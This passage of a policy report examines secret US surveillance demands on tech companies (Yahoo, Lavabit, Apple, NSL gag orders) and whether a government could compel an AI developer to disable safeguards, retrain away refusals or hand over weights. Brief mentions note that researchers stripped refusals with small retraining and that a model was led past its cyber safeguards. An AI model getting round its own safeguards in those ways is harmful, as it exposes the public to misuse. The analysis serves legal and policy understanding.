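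The Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2014) contains the government's response, a request for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, if the court refused the suspension and Yahoo still had not begun to comply a day later. ZwillGen calculated that the fine would exceed $25 million in the first month and $400 million in the second. The court refused the suspension, and Yahoo began complying under threat of contempt, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*. The company never paid the fine. The NZ Herald reported that the Justice Department later defended its motion as a way to secure compliance with a lawful order.

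On 22 August 2008 the FISCR upheld the ruling. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the case, it held that foreign intelligence collection was a special need that did not require a traditional warrant, and that the programme's safeguards made it reasonable. But the courts agreed with Yahoo that a company could invoke its users' constitutional rights, which the government had disputed. This mattered to every later company, because otherwise nobody could have challenged a directive until prosecutors used the results against a defendant. Yahoo's resistance also delayed collection from its service by about six months.

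The FISCR published a redacted opinion in January 2009 without Yahoo's name. The government had told the lawyers they might have to wait 25 years to discuss the case. It let them reveal Yahoo's name only in June 2013, after Snowden's leaks. Yahoo released more than 1,500 pages in September 2014, and the last unsealed documents followed in 2016.

### PRISM and the companies' denials

Snowden's documents included slides on PRISM, the NSA's name for collecting from web companies under Section 702 and its predecessor. The slides listed nine services, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple, and described collection "directly from the servers". The companies replied that they did not give any government direct access to their servers, and several said they had never heard of PRISM.

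The Yahoo papers partly support this. Olsen's declaration shows the government giving Yahoo's technical staff particular accounts to collect from, which is consistent with the companies' account that they answered specific requests. The New York Times' *Government's Threat of Daily Fine for Yahoo Shows Aggressive Push for Data* calls the records perhaps the clearest corroboration yet of the companies' denials. The slides were probably wrong, or at least loosely worded, about how the data reached the NSA.

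Even so, users could learn very little from a denial of direct access, because a company can answer requests one account at a time and still hand over a great deal. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year under Section 702. It also meant little that a company had never heard of PRISM, since the NSA had no reason to tell it the programme's internal name. An AI developer could likewise truthfully deny giving an agency direct access to its servers while sending that agency thousands of users' conversations.

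### Yahoo's email scanning

When Yahoo published its court papers in September 2014, its general counsel, Ron Bell, wrote that "we had to fight every step of the way", as Lever reported in *US threatened Yahoo with huge fine over surveillance* (2014). The next year Yahoo received a much broader demand and did not fight it. Reuters reported in October 2016, citing former employees, that Yahoo had built software in 2015 to search all its users' incoming email for a set of characters supplied by US intelligence. The New York Times then reported that a FISC judge had ordered the search, that the characters were linked to a foreign terrorist group, and that Yahoo had adapted a filter it already used against spam and child abuse images.

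Bell and the chief executive, Marissa Mayer, had asked the email engineers to do the work without telling the security team. The security team found the software within weeks and at first thought hackers had installed it. Alex Stamos, the security chief, resigned after learning that Mayer had approved it, and told his staff that the decision had put users' security at risk. According to Reuters, Yahoo's executives complied partly because they expected to lose in court. Yahoo called the article misleading and said the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems", which left open whether it had existed in 2015.

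| Company | Demand | Choice | Cost to the company | Outcome | Delay before the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwest, from 2001 | Voluntary requests for call records | Refused, possibly after agreeing to one | Lost contracts, according to its former chief executive; disputed | No known order followed | Up to five years |
| AT&T, from 2001 | Voluntary requests for calls, emails and records | Cooperated | Lawsuits | Retroactive immunity in 2008 | More than four years |
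| Telephone carriers, 2006–2015 | Secret court orders for all call records | Complied; one, reportedly Verizon, went to court in 2014 | None known | Challenge failed; an appeals court rejected the programme in 2015 | Seven years for the orders, three months for the challenge |
| Yahoo, 2007–2008 | Directives to collect from foreigners' accounts | Refused, then complied while appealing | Legal fees and the threat of escalating fines | Lost, but won the right to argue for its users | More than five years for its name, almost seven for the papers |
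| Other PRISM companies, from 2007 | The same kind of directives | Complied, as far as anyone knows | Damage to their reputations in 2013 | Collection continued | Up to six years |
| Yahoo, 2015 | Order to search all incoming email | Complied | Loss of its security chief | Officials said in 2016 that the search had ended | About a year and a half |

The public learned of every programme in the table from leaks or from current or former employees. Court papers added most of the detail later. The Verizon challenge became public quickly because the programme it concerned was no longer secret.

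### Why companies comply

Fines that keep doubling are a powerful incentive even for a very rich company. At the rate the government proposed for Yahoo, the daily fine would pass $1 billion in the thirteenth week. A company can risk losing in court, but it can't afford the fines for continuing to refuse after it has lost.

Before a court rules, companies are influenced more by who might sue them. Company C, the carrier that wanted a court order in 2006 and Yahoo in 2007 all had reason to fear lawsuits from their own customers, and all three asked to be legally compelled in some way. The 2008 act eased that fear by giving immunity to companies that comply with Section 702 directives and to those that had helped earlier. Immunity is fair to a company that has to obey an order, but the company is also the only party that can see the order, and immunity removes its main financial reason to check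 whether the order is lawful.

Secret precedent also discourages companies from resisting. The government got the FISC's permission to show other technology companies the court's ruling against Yahoo, and used it to persuade them to comply, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*, which relies on the Washington Post. The PRISM slides list starting dates for Google, Facebook and Apple after Yahoo's defeat, which is consistent with that report but doesn't show why each company agreed. A company's lawyers would have had trouble finding any rulings themselves. The legal scholar Laura Donohue counts six public opinions from the two FISA courts between 1978 and 2012, and 88 by early 2021. The government knew every case, including any it had lost, and could choose which ones to mention.

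Companies that sell to the government have more to lose by refusing. According to USA Today, Qwest already had classified contracts and hoped for more when the NSA approached it. Nacchio's claim of retaliation could influence other executives if they find it plausible, even if it is false. They may also never hear of refusals that had no consequences, such as Company F's.

Finally, very few people at the company take part in the decision. Nobody at Company D, an internet provider that gave the NSA limited help, had the clearance to store the agency's letters, so the NSA kept them. This secrecy keeps out colleagues who might object, as Stamos did. It can fail when the surveillance needs new equipment or software, which other employees may notice in the course of their work, as Klein and Yahoo's security engineers did. Exporting one customer's records to answer an ordinary order leaves much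 less for anyone to find.

### How far this applies to AI developers

The public record is too incomplete to show how often companies resist. Successful resistance may never become public. The company that defeated part of a Section 702 directive in 2022 is still unnamed, and the public knows about Companies F and G only because Snowden leaked a draft report. Other companies may have talked officials out of a demand before anyone filed anything. Cooperation can also stay hidden. The inspector general wrote that the NSA had relationships with more than 100 American companies, and the public knows the details of only a few. Apple's refusal to help the FBI unlock an iPhone in 2016 is famous partly because that court order was public.

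Selection bias is a smaller problem for the bulk telephone orders, because Judge Eagan was in a position to know about every order. She reported that no company had challenged one in seven years. Her report is a better guide than Yahoo's case to how companies respond to secret court orders, though it covers only a few carriers and one programme. An AI developer that receives an order for some users' conversations would probably comply too. It might first ask a court to narrow the order, and because of Yahoo's case it could argue for its users' rights when it did.

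The carriers had long-standing classified relationships with the NSA and controlled cables it could not do without. An AI developer has similar control over its stored chats, since usually only it or its cloud host has them. The government therefore has reason to fight for those chats in court, and is unlikely to give up as easily as it did with Company G. An agency that wants to use a model, however, can often buy one from a competitor. That makes refusing safer for the developer, because the government has less reason to force it to comply, but it also means the refusal protects people less.

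Developers have also published their restrictions, so secretly agreeing to a government request is riskier for them than it was for AT&T, because an employee who finds out can cite those restrictions. That alone may not deter them much, though, since federal law already required the carriers to protect customers' records and some handed them over anyway.

A published restriction is most useful while the government is asking for help rather than ordering it. The companies that stayed out of the NSA's programme in 2002 and 2003 did so at that stage, after their lawyers had hesitated or the company had worried about being sued. A clear rule against mass domestic surveillance gives a developer's lawyers another reason to hesitate and its executives an answer to a friendly official who wants help quickly. The rule has no legal force against a court order. To resist one, the developer has to argue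 that the order is unlawful or that the law doesn't allow the government to demand that kind of help. Yahoo apparently never made the second argument in 2015, when the government wanted it to search every user's mail with software that Yahoo had to adapt.

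## Whether a government can order a developer to change its model

In 2015, US intelligence needed Yahoo to adapt software as well as hand over data so that incoming email could be searched. A government might ask more of an AI developer. In the case of the man from the engineering firm, the FBI might want the developer to search every stored chat for a phrase from a document it thinks he leaked, or to send it his prompts as he types them. The government might want a safeguard switched off only for him, if agents hope he will reveal more to a chatbot that answers questions it normally refuses, or only for an intelligence agency that wants to analyse surveillance data with the model. It might also want the developer to retrain the model to remove some of its refusals, or to hand over the weights so that government engineers can do the retraining.

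The more a government demands of a developer, the less law there is to support the demand. US law clearly lets the government order a developer to monitor one account live, but nobody has publicly tested whether it lets the government force a developer to retrain its model.

### The duty to assist

An order under Title I of FISA can direct a company to provide all the "technical assistance necessary" for surveillance, while keeping the surveillance secret and interfering as little as possible with the target's service. Section 702 and the ordinary wiretap statute use similar wording, and the government pays for the help.

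None of these clauses mentions writing new software. The government can argue that technical assistance includes writing it, and a company can answer that Congress meant help with the equipment the company already had. No published FISC opinion settles the point.

The government lost once because of the limit on interference, in a 2003 case before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A company ran an in-car system that connected drivers to an operator at the press of a button. If a car was stolen, the company could also open a line to it and listen. The FBI obtained wiretap orders to use that function on a suspect's car. While agents listened, the rest of the system stopped working, so a driver who pressed the emergency button would not have reached the company's operators. The court held, by two votes to one, that the wiretap statute covered the company, but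 that an order that disabled the service entirely caused more than a minimum of interference. The dissenting judge thought the statute required only that interference be kept as low as the surveillance allowed.

This precedent would rarely help an AI developer. The car company won because the surveillance broke its product, but a developer can copy a user's prompts without affecting the chatbot.

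### Searching chats and watching an account

To search one person's stored chats, the government needs only the powers that already apply to that person's account. Searching everyone's chats for a phrase is harder to justify. Section 702 requires the government to target particular people abroad, and since 2024 it has barred collecting messages that merely mention a target. A prosecutor could try a reverse prompt warrant, and the developer could object that this would mean searching the chats of millions of people whom nobody suspects. But if the press reports about Yahoo are right, a FISC judge has already approved a search of every user's mail for one set of characters.

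A developer would also struggle to argue that the work was too difficult, because it could adapt one of its misuse classifiers to look for a topic, much as Yahoo adapted its spam filter. A classifier can recognise discussion of a planned protest without matching a particular phrase, so the search could be much broader than Yahoo's.

The government has a stronger legal basis for live monitoring of the man's account, because Title I and the wiretap statute exist for that purpose. The developer would have more grounds to object if its encryption prevented it from reading one account without exposing others. Lavabit, a small email service in Texas with about 400,000 users, was in that position.

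In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order to record whom one Lavabit user was writing to, and when. The user was almost certainly Edward Snowden, because the government failed to black out his email address in court papers it released later. Lavabit encrypted its traffic, so the FBI demanded the private keys, which also protected every other customer. The owner, Ladar Levison, offered to write code that would log only the one account, for $2,000. Prosecutors refused, partly because he proposed to deliver the data only at the end of the 60-day order and they would have had to trust him to collect it. A judge ordered him to hand over the keys. He supplied them as 11 pages of tiny print, and the judge then fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy. Levison gave in after two days and closed the service, telling users that he could not explain why.

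In 2014 an appeals court upheld the finding of contempt without deciding whether the government was entitled to the keys, because Levison had not raised his main arguments in the trial court. He had no lawyer at some of the early hearings. A developer that receives a secret order therefore has to raise every objection at the start, with whichever lawyers it is allowed to consult. It also couldn't easily shut down its service as Levison did, since closing a service with hundreds of millions of users would harm far more people than the order did.

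### Switching off a safeguard for one customer

FISA's assistance clauses are a weak basis for ordering a developer to change its model. If the customer is the suspect, the FBI can already read whatever he types, so it would struggle to show that it needs the chatbot to answer more freely. If the customer is an intelligence agency, the model would be analysing data the agency already has, but the clauses cover help with collecting communications.

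The government might turn to the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their other powers. In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers dialled from two lines. The court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, whether the order put an unreasonable burden on it, and whether the FBI needed its help. The company was a regulated utility, the order required little work, and the FBI had no other practical way to record the numbers.

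Apple tested the limits of this act in 2016, when the FBI wanted to open an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove the delays between passcode attempts and the feature that could erase the phone after ten failures, so that the FBI could keep guessing. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten staff two to four weeks, and argued that other governments and prosecutors would soon ask for the same tool. The government dropped the case that March, after an outside contractor got into the phone. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI's technical staff had not tried every option before the bureau told the court it needed Apple's help. Apple could not have known that at the time, and a company fighting a secret order would know even less about the government's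 alternatives.

In New York, a magistrate judge refused a similar request in a drug case. That phone ran older software, which Apple could bypass without writing anything new, as it had for investigators dozens of times. The judge still held that the All Writs Act did not apply, because Congress had considered legislation on this kind of help and had not required it. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes the decision as saying that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The government appealed, then withdrew when someone supplied the passcode. No appeals court ruled on either case.

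An AI developer would have a weaker argument than Apple had in California that the order is burdensome. Developers already relax safeguards for customers they have vetted, so doing it for one more account may take only a change of settings. The New York ruling suggests that a court may lack the power to order even an easy task, but other judges don't have to follow it. The developer's position also depends on whose account the order covers. An order about the suspect's account could support an existing warrant, but an agency that wants to use its own account to run a model over records it bought from a data broker has no warrant for the court to support, and would need a different law.

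### The Defense Production Act

That law could be the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law from the Korean War that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials threatened to invoke the act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

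The government regularly uses Title I of the Defense Production Act to move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Title I also lets the president make companies accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Administrations used the allocation power to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents had rarely used it since Korea.

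Whether the act could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its contractual bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons depends largely on what counts as the product. The government would say it wants the same model with the same weights on different terms. Anthropic would say that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Regulations under the act let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise.

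Scholars disagree about which side has the better case. Baker argues that if Congress had meant to make companies supply products they don't ordinarily sell, it should have said so clearly. Some federal agencies have assumed that Congress did mean this. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the act applies to AI, thinks neither argument is "a slam dunk", while Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation favours the government. When President Biden used the act to make AI companies report on their models, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, took a narrow view of it, arguing that earlier presidents had used it for tangible supply and production crises. Anthropic's exceptions for selected agencies would help the government somewhat, because they show that the company can change its terms without changing the model.

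Forced retraining would be harder to defend because a retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the Supreme Court has grown suspicious of agencies that claim vast powers under vague statutes. According to Rozenshtein, the government's best textual argument is that the act defines "services" to include developing critical technology.

Such an order would also face practical obstacles. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a leading AI company, describes a hypothetical case in which the government forces Anthropic to train refusals out of its model. Officials cannot specify exactly what they want, because nobody fully understands how a model's refusals relate to its abilities. Staff work slowly, senior researchers resign, and the new version takes twice as long as usual. The scenario may overstate the difficulty. Researchers have removed refusals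 from several models with a small amount of extra training, so a judge might doubt a developer that called the job impossible.

If the government had the weights, it could do that training itself, just as Lavabit's keys would have let the FBI act without Levison. But Congress let the DPA's original power to requisition property lapse in 1953, so the government would have to read the allocation power broadly enough to cover a seizure, and the Constitution would require it to pay.

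Wilfully disobeying a DPA order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. Bullock expects a developer to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order within days. The act has no gag like the one for NSLs, though the government could classify an order about classified work. The act also protects companies from being sued for what they do to comply, so a developer's customers probably could not claim damages if it obeyed the order.

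Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk instead, which led to a separate court case. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. That March, Warren asked Hegseth whether his department had invoked the DPA against any frontier AI developer or drafted plans to do so.

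The threat can still work without an order, because an executive who isn't sure of winning may prefer to negotiate. President Trump has since said that the government can use the act to rein in AI (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). The act's main powers were due to lapse on 30 September. In early September, the president signed a stopgap spending law that moved the date to 11 December, according to a draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). A House bill would renew the act for five years and limit the priority powers to declared emergencies and disasters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). This limit would be modest, because the president can declare a national emergency himself.

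### Model design as protected speech

Apple argued in 2016 that forcing it to write code was forcing it to speak, which the First Amendment generally forbids. AI developers can make a similar argument about training. *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026), filed by free speech and digital rights groups in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, calls Claude "fundamentally expressive". People at Anthropic decided what the model should say and refuse, and wrote a usage policy to match. On this view, an order to remove the safeguards would make the company change its expression to suit the government. The brief relies on Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated some of social media companies' choices about what to show users as protected speech.

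One reply to the claim that a model's safeguards are protected speech is that a developer doesn't choose the model's answers as an editor chooses articles. In Moody, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company still expresses anything when it leaves such decisions to an AI system. Courts have also accepted that computer code can be speech while allowing the government to regulate what the code does, and a classifier that blocks certain requests seems closer to a function of the software than to an opinion. If an analyst on a secure network receives an answer that Claude would normally refuse to give, nobody will take it for Anthropic's view. Even if the safeguards are protected speech, a court might find that national security outweighs the protection.

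The speech argument is strongest against forced retraining, because the company would have to build a model around values it rejects. It is weaker against an order to switch off a classifier for one account, and it has little force against an order to copy a user's prompts. The brief also accuses the Pentagon of retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and quotes officials who attacked the company's ideology. A developer facing a secret order would probably have no such quotations to cite.

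### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the government used export control law to stop a developer from offering its models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it. In a letter on the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

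The letter was an "is informed" notice, a confidential notice that immediately requires one company to have a licence to export something. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

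The difficult legal question was whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that a chatbot user receives only answers, not the weights or source code, and that regulators had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The Commerce Department could reply that foreign companies can extract some of the technology by training their own models on the answers. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible but doubted that it covered all remote use. He noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

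Anthropic announced the order within hours in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and Bloomberg published the letter containing the order four days later. This was not fully secret legal process, since Anthropic was evidently free to discuss it. But the letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said it had received only spoken evidence of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

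Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix this or withdraw the model. But Anthropic said weaker models could do the same things. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that none needed to.

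On 26 June Commerce let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government more early access to new models and their safeguards, as well as computing power for joint research. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

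The letter restricted who could use the model but did not order Anthropic to change the model itself. Anthropic changed its safeguards while trying to get the restriction lifted. The change made a safeguard stricter, but the government could use the same pressure to have one loosened. A loosened safeguard would also be easier to hide than the restriction was. Outsiders noticed at once when two popular models disappeared, but they would have no way to notice a classifier switched off for one agency's account. Congress may create a more direct power. According to CyberScoop, a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would let the federal cybersecurity agency order developers to build in ways to slow or shut down their systems.

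### The missing case

No public case shows a government secretly ordering a developer to alter an AI model, but that is weak evidence that it has never happened. A gag order would stop the company from disclosing the order, and any FISC ruling would probably be classified. Yahoo's name and the bulk telephone orders each stayed secret for more than five years. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, and a developer that received such an order in 2024 could easily still be keeping it secret.

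Ordinary criminal courts can keep these disputes secret too. In 2018, Reuters reported that the Justice Department had tried to make Facebook break the encryption on Messenger voice calls so investigators could listen to a suspected gang member. A judge in California apparently refused. The ruling stayed sealed even after the ACLU and others went to court to unseal it, so other companies cannot use its reasoning. In 2025, leaks revealed that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted backups.

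The lack of a known case is slightly stronger evidence that no government has ordered a developer to retrain a model than that none has ordered a smaller change. Retraining a large model and testing the result would involve many engineers, and one of them might object or talk, as people at AT&T and Yahoo did. One or two people could switch off a classifier for a single account in an afternoon, and their colleagues might assume it was an ordinary exception for a trusted customer.

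## Gag orders and how companies have fought them

The kind of demand a developer receives for the man's data determines how long it must keep the demand secret and whom it can tell in the meantime.

### The rules for each kind of demand

With an NSL, the FBI imposes the gag itself. A senior official, such as the head of a field office, certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The company can tell a lawyer and anyone whose help it needs to comply, but it needs the FBI's permission to tell anyone else. The gag also binds everyone the company tells. According to the Ninth Circuit's *In re National Security Letter* (2022), the FBI has to review the gag three years after opening the investigation and again when closing it. If the FBI keeps the gag at the closing review, it never has to review the gag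 again unless the company objects.

The NSL statute sets no penalty for breaking the gag. The government would first have to get a court order enforcing it, and the court could then punish further disclosure as contempt. Under a separate law, someone who has been notified of the gag and knowingly breaks it with intent to obstruct an investigation commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. An employee who warned the suspect would clearly risk prison, but one who told a reporter because she thought the letter was unlawful could argue that she had no intent to obstruct.

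A judge has to approve a gag order for an ordinary warrant or subpoena. The Stored Communications Act sets no time limit on the gag. It also doesn't name anyone the company may tell, so the order has to make an exception for the company's lawyers, as orders commonly do. Violating the order is contempt of court.

A FISA order imposes secrecy automatically, without anyone having to certify that disclosing it would do harm. Title I orders and Section 702 directives require the company to protect the secrecy of the surveillance and to keep any records about it under government-approved security rules. The secrecy has no end date. A company can consult a lawyer about challenging the order, but the lawyer generally needs a security clearance to see classified material. Anyone who leaks classified information about communications intelligence risks a finding of contempt and up to ten years in prison.

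Even critics of these gags accept that some are necessary. Jamie Raskin, a Democratic congressman who wants stricter limits on them, told the House in August 2026 that immediate notice might endanger an undercover agent (Congressional Record, 2026). In intelligence cases, even a small disclosure can warn a target. If a little-used service announced its first NSL, a spy who had recently switched to it might conclude that the FBI had followed him.

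### Nicholas Merrill's eleven years

Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet provider in New York, received an NSL in 2004. The law barred him from telling anyone about it, with no end date, and gave him no clear way to challenge it in court. He sued as "John Doe" with the ACLU's help, and a judge ruled for him that year. In 2006 Congress gave recipients a right to challenge gags, but judges had to accept the FBI's certification that disclosure would cause harm unless they found it was made in bad faith.

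The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, rejected that rule in 2008 in Doe v. Mukasey. It drew on Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Under Freedman, a censor can block speech only briefly before court review, the review must be quick, and the censor must go to court and prove its case. The Second Circuit considered an NSL gag an atypical case of censorship, because most recipients had no wish to speak before the letter arrived. It still required the government to go to court whenever a recipient objected, and to show a good reason for the gag. The judges upheld the statute by reading this procedure into it.

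Merrill remained under the gag after the ruling, even though the FBI had dropped its demand for his customer's records in 2006. A settlement let him identify himself in 2010, and a judge lifted the rest of the gag in 2015. After eleven years, Merrill could reveal that the FBI had claimed the power to obtain a customer's web browsing history, online purchases and correspondents' internet addresses. This claim went far beyond the short list of records that Justice Department lawyers settled on in 2008.

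The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 wrote the Mukasey procedure into the statute. A company now only has to tell the government that it objects, and the government must then apply to a court within 30 days. The application must give specific facts, and the judge no longer has to treat the certification as conclusive. The act also required the FBI's internal reviews and let companies publish approximate totals.

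### The constitutional challenges in California

CREDO Mobile, a phone company, and Cloudflare, which helps websites run quickly and securely, challenged five letters they received between 2011 and 2013. A federal judge in San Francisco held the gag provisions unconstitutional in 2013, but upheld them after Congress amended the law. The Ninth Circuit also upheld the amended provisions in 2017, and it amended its opinion in 2022.

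The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government has to prove that the restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that no milder rule would work as well. The companies accepted that national security was a compelling interest, but argued that a company with millions of customers could reveal that it had received one national security letter without tipping off anyone. The court replied that the FBI has to judge each recipient individually, and could not properly certify harm if the company's size made disclosure harmless. An AI developer with hundreds of millions of users could use that reply to challenge a gag on disclosing that it had received a letter. The judge might still side with the FBI based on classified evidence that the developer never sees.

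CREDO did win part of its case. The San Francisco judge found that the government had not justified the gags on the two letters from 2013, and the government dropped its appeal. So a company can defeat a particular gag on the facts even if the court upholds the law.

These gags can last for years. In a related case, an unnamed provider that received three NSLs in 2011 asked for court review in 2018. The judge read confidential statements and kept the gags in force "unless and until the Government informs it otherwise". The provider accepted that secrecy was still necessary but wanted the judge to schedule regular reviews. The Ninth Circuit refused to require this (*In re Three National Security Letters*, 2022), because the provider could get another review at any time by writing a short request.

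That assumes asking is easy, but *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design* (Wexler, 2014) argues that a recipient may fear reprisals or lack money for a lawyer, and can't find out whether other companies feel the same way. The government had told courts that only a handful of recipients planned to challenge their gags, and took this as a sign that few wanted to speak. It had also warned that the FBI could handle reviewing only a small part of its letters. The procedure from Mukasey therefore depends on most companies not challenging their gags.

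Twitter wanted to publish more exact figures on the national security demands it had received in late 2013. The FBI blacked out parts of its draft report. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Merrick Garland* (2023), the Ninth Circuit again applied strict scrutiny, read classified evidence and upheld the redactions. EFF called the decision "a new low in judicial deference", and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

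### The fight over ordinary warrants

In April 2016, Microsoft sued the Justice Department over secrecy orders under the Stored Communications Act. It had received more than 2,500 of them in 18 months, and about two-thirds had no end date. A judge in Seattle compared indefinite gags to permanent injunctions against speech and let Microsoft's First Amendment claim proceed. He dismissed its claim that secret searches violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights, because he thought only the customers could assert those rights. In 2008, the secret surveillance courts had allowed Yahoo to assert its customers' Fourth Amendment rights.

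Microsoft's case ended without a final ruling. In October 2017, the Justice Department told prosecutors to justify each gag order individually and normally to request no more than a year, and Microsoft dropped the suit. Raskin said that by August 2026 the department's limit was three years and that it could ignore its own policy at any time.

In January 2023, the special counsel Jack Smith obtained a warrant for Donald Trump's Twitter account, along with an order barring Twitter from disclosing it. Twitter delayed handing over the data while it contested the gag order, and finished three days after the court's deadline. The judge had set a fine of $50,000 a day, doubling daily, so Twitter owed $350,000. The D.C. Circuit (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the fine and found that the gag order satisfied the First Amendment even under strict scrutiny. A company that wants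 to tell a user about a search may therefore have to hand over the user's data before any court decides whether the company can tell them.

The company, now called X, won its next case. In December 2023, prosecutors in Washington, with no particular subpoena in hand, asked for a gag order they could attach to any subpoena they issued in one investigation over the following year. A magistrate judge approved it the same day and left prosecutors to decide, each time, whether disclosure would do harm. The D.C. Circuit held in *In re Sealed Case* (2025) that the statute requires a court to make that decision. It did not rule on the First Amendment, and it left open whether a narrower advance order might be lawful.

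Companies have generally done better arguing that officials skipped a required step or failed to prove their case. Broader constitutional arguments have mostly failed since 2015, because courts readily accept the government's interest in secrecy and consider the chance to ask for review an adequate safeguard.

Outsiders have trouble checking whether judges now follow the 2025 ruling. Empower Oversight, a watchdog group, wants to read the applications for gag orders on a set of subpoenas. The subpoenas sought the phone and email records of people who had been investigating the Justice Department for Congress. According to Empower Oversight (2025), the department says that anything mentioning a grand jury must stay sealed permanently. The Law360 commentary *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox* warns that courts may demand a better process without the public ever seeing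 them apply it.

Congress may tighten the rules. On 31 August 2026 the House passed the NDO Fairness Act for the third time, according to Reform Government Surveillance (2026), a coalition of technology companies. The bill, as printed in the Congressional Record's *NDO Fairness Act of 2025* (2026), would limit most secrecy orders to 90 days and allow extensions only if a judge again gives written reasons. A judge would have to read each warrant or subpoena before approving a gag on it. A company that contested the gag could withhold the data for 72 hours, which would have given Twitter a little more time. The Senate had referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee by mid-September, according to FastDemocracy's *NDO Fairness Act of 2025*. The bill would not change the rules for NSLs or FISA orders.

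Companies also receive secrecy demands that may have no legal force. In September, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Pramila Jayapal called for an investigation of federal subpoenas that included nondisclosure provisions and threatened legal consequences, according to Law360's *Dems Call Subpoenas' Secrecy Request 'Abuse Of Authority'*. A developer's lawyers should check whether a statute or court order supports the secrecy language before treating it as binding.

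### How many gagged letters become public

In *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (2025), Bellon, Haller and colleagues at the University of California San Diego studied how much the public can learn about NSLs. They combined government statistics with the transparency reports of 55 American companies, 41 of which gave some information on NSLs. They also collected 360 letters that recipients had published after the FBI or a court lifted the gag. Google had published 272 of these and Apple 45.

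Companies published only 0.3% of the letters issued from 2015 to 2020. All but two of the letters in the collection appeared after the USA FREEDOM Act took effect in June 2015, so the act probably helped, though for very few letters. The FBI may have lifted the gags on many more letters, because a company may not publish a letter even when it is free to.

The study can't show how long a typical gag lasts either. Recent letters seem to have become public faster, partly because those with long gags are still secret. The researchers tried to correct for this with a simple statistical model but got implausible results.

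The companies' figures were broadly consistent with the government's. After 2013 the two rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.77. The official total was higher than the maximum possible total from the companies' approximate figures, so many letters must have gone to companies outside the sample.

The official figures also contradicted each other. For 2021, the intelligence director's office reported 39,214 requests for information in NSLs, while the Justice Department's figures added up to 31,825. A figure for 2019 apparently had two digits swapped. Bellon and colleagues found no sign that anyone had publicly noticed either error before they alerted the government, which agreed to correct both. If nobody checks the totals, a sudden rise in secret demands could also go unnoticed.

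### Who at an AI developer could know

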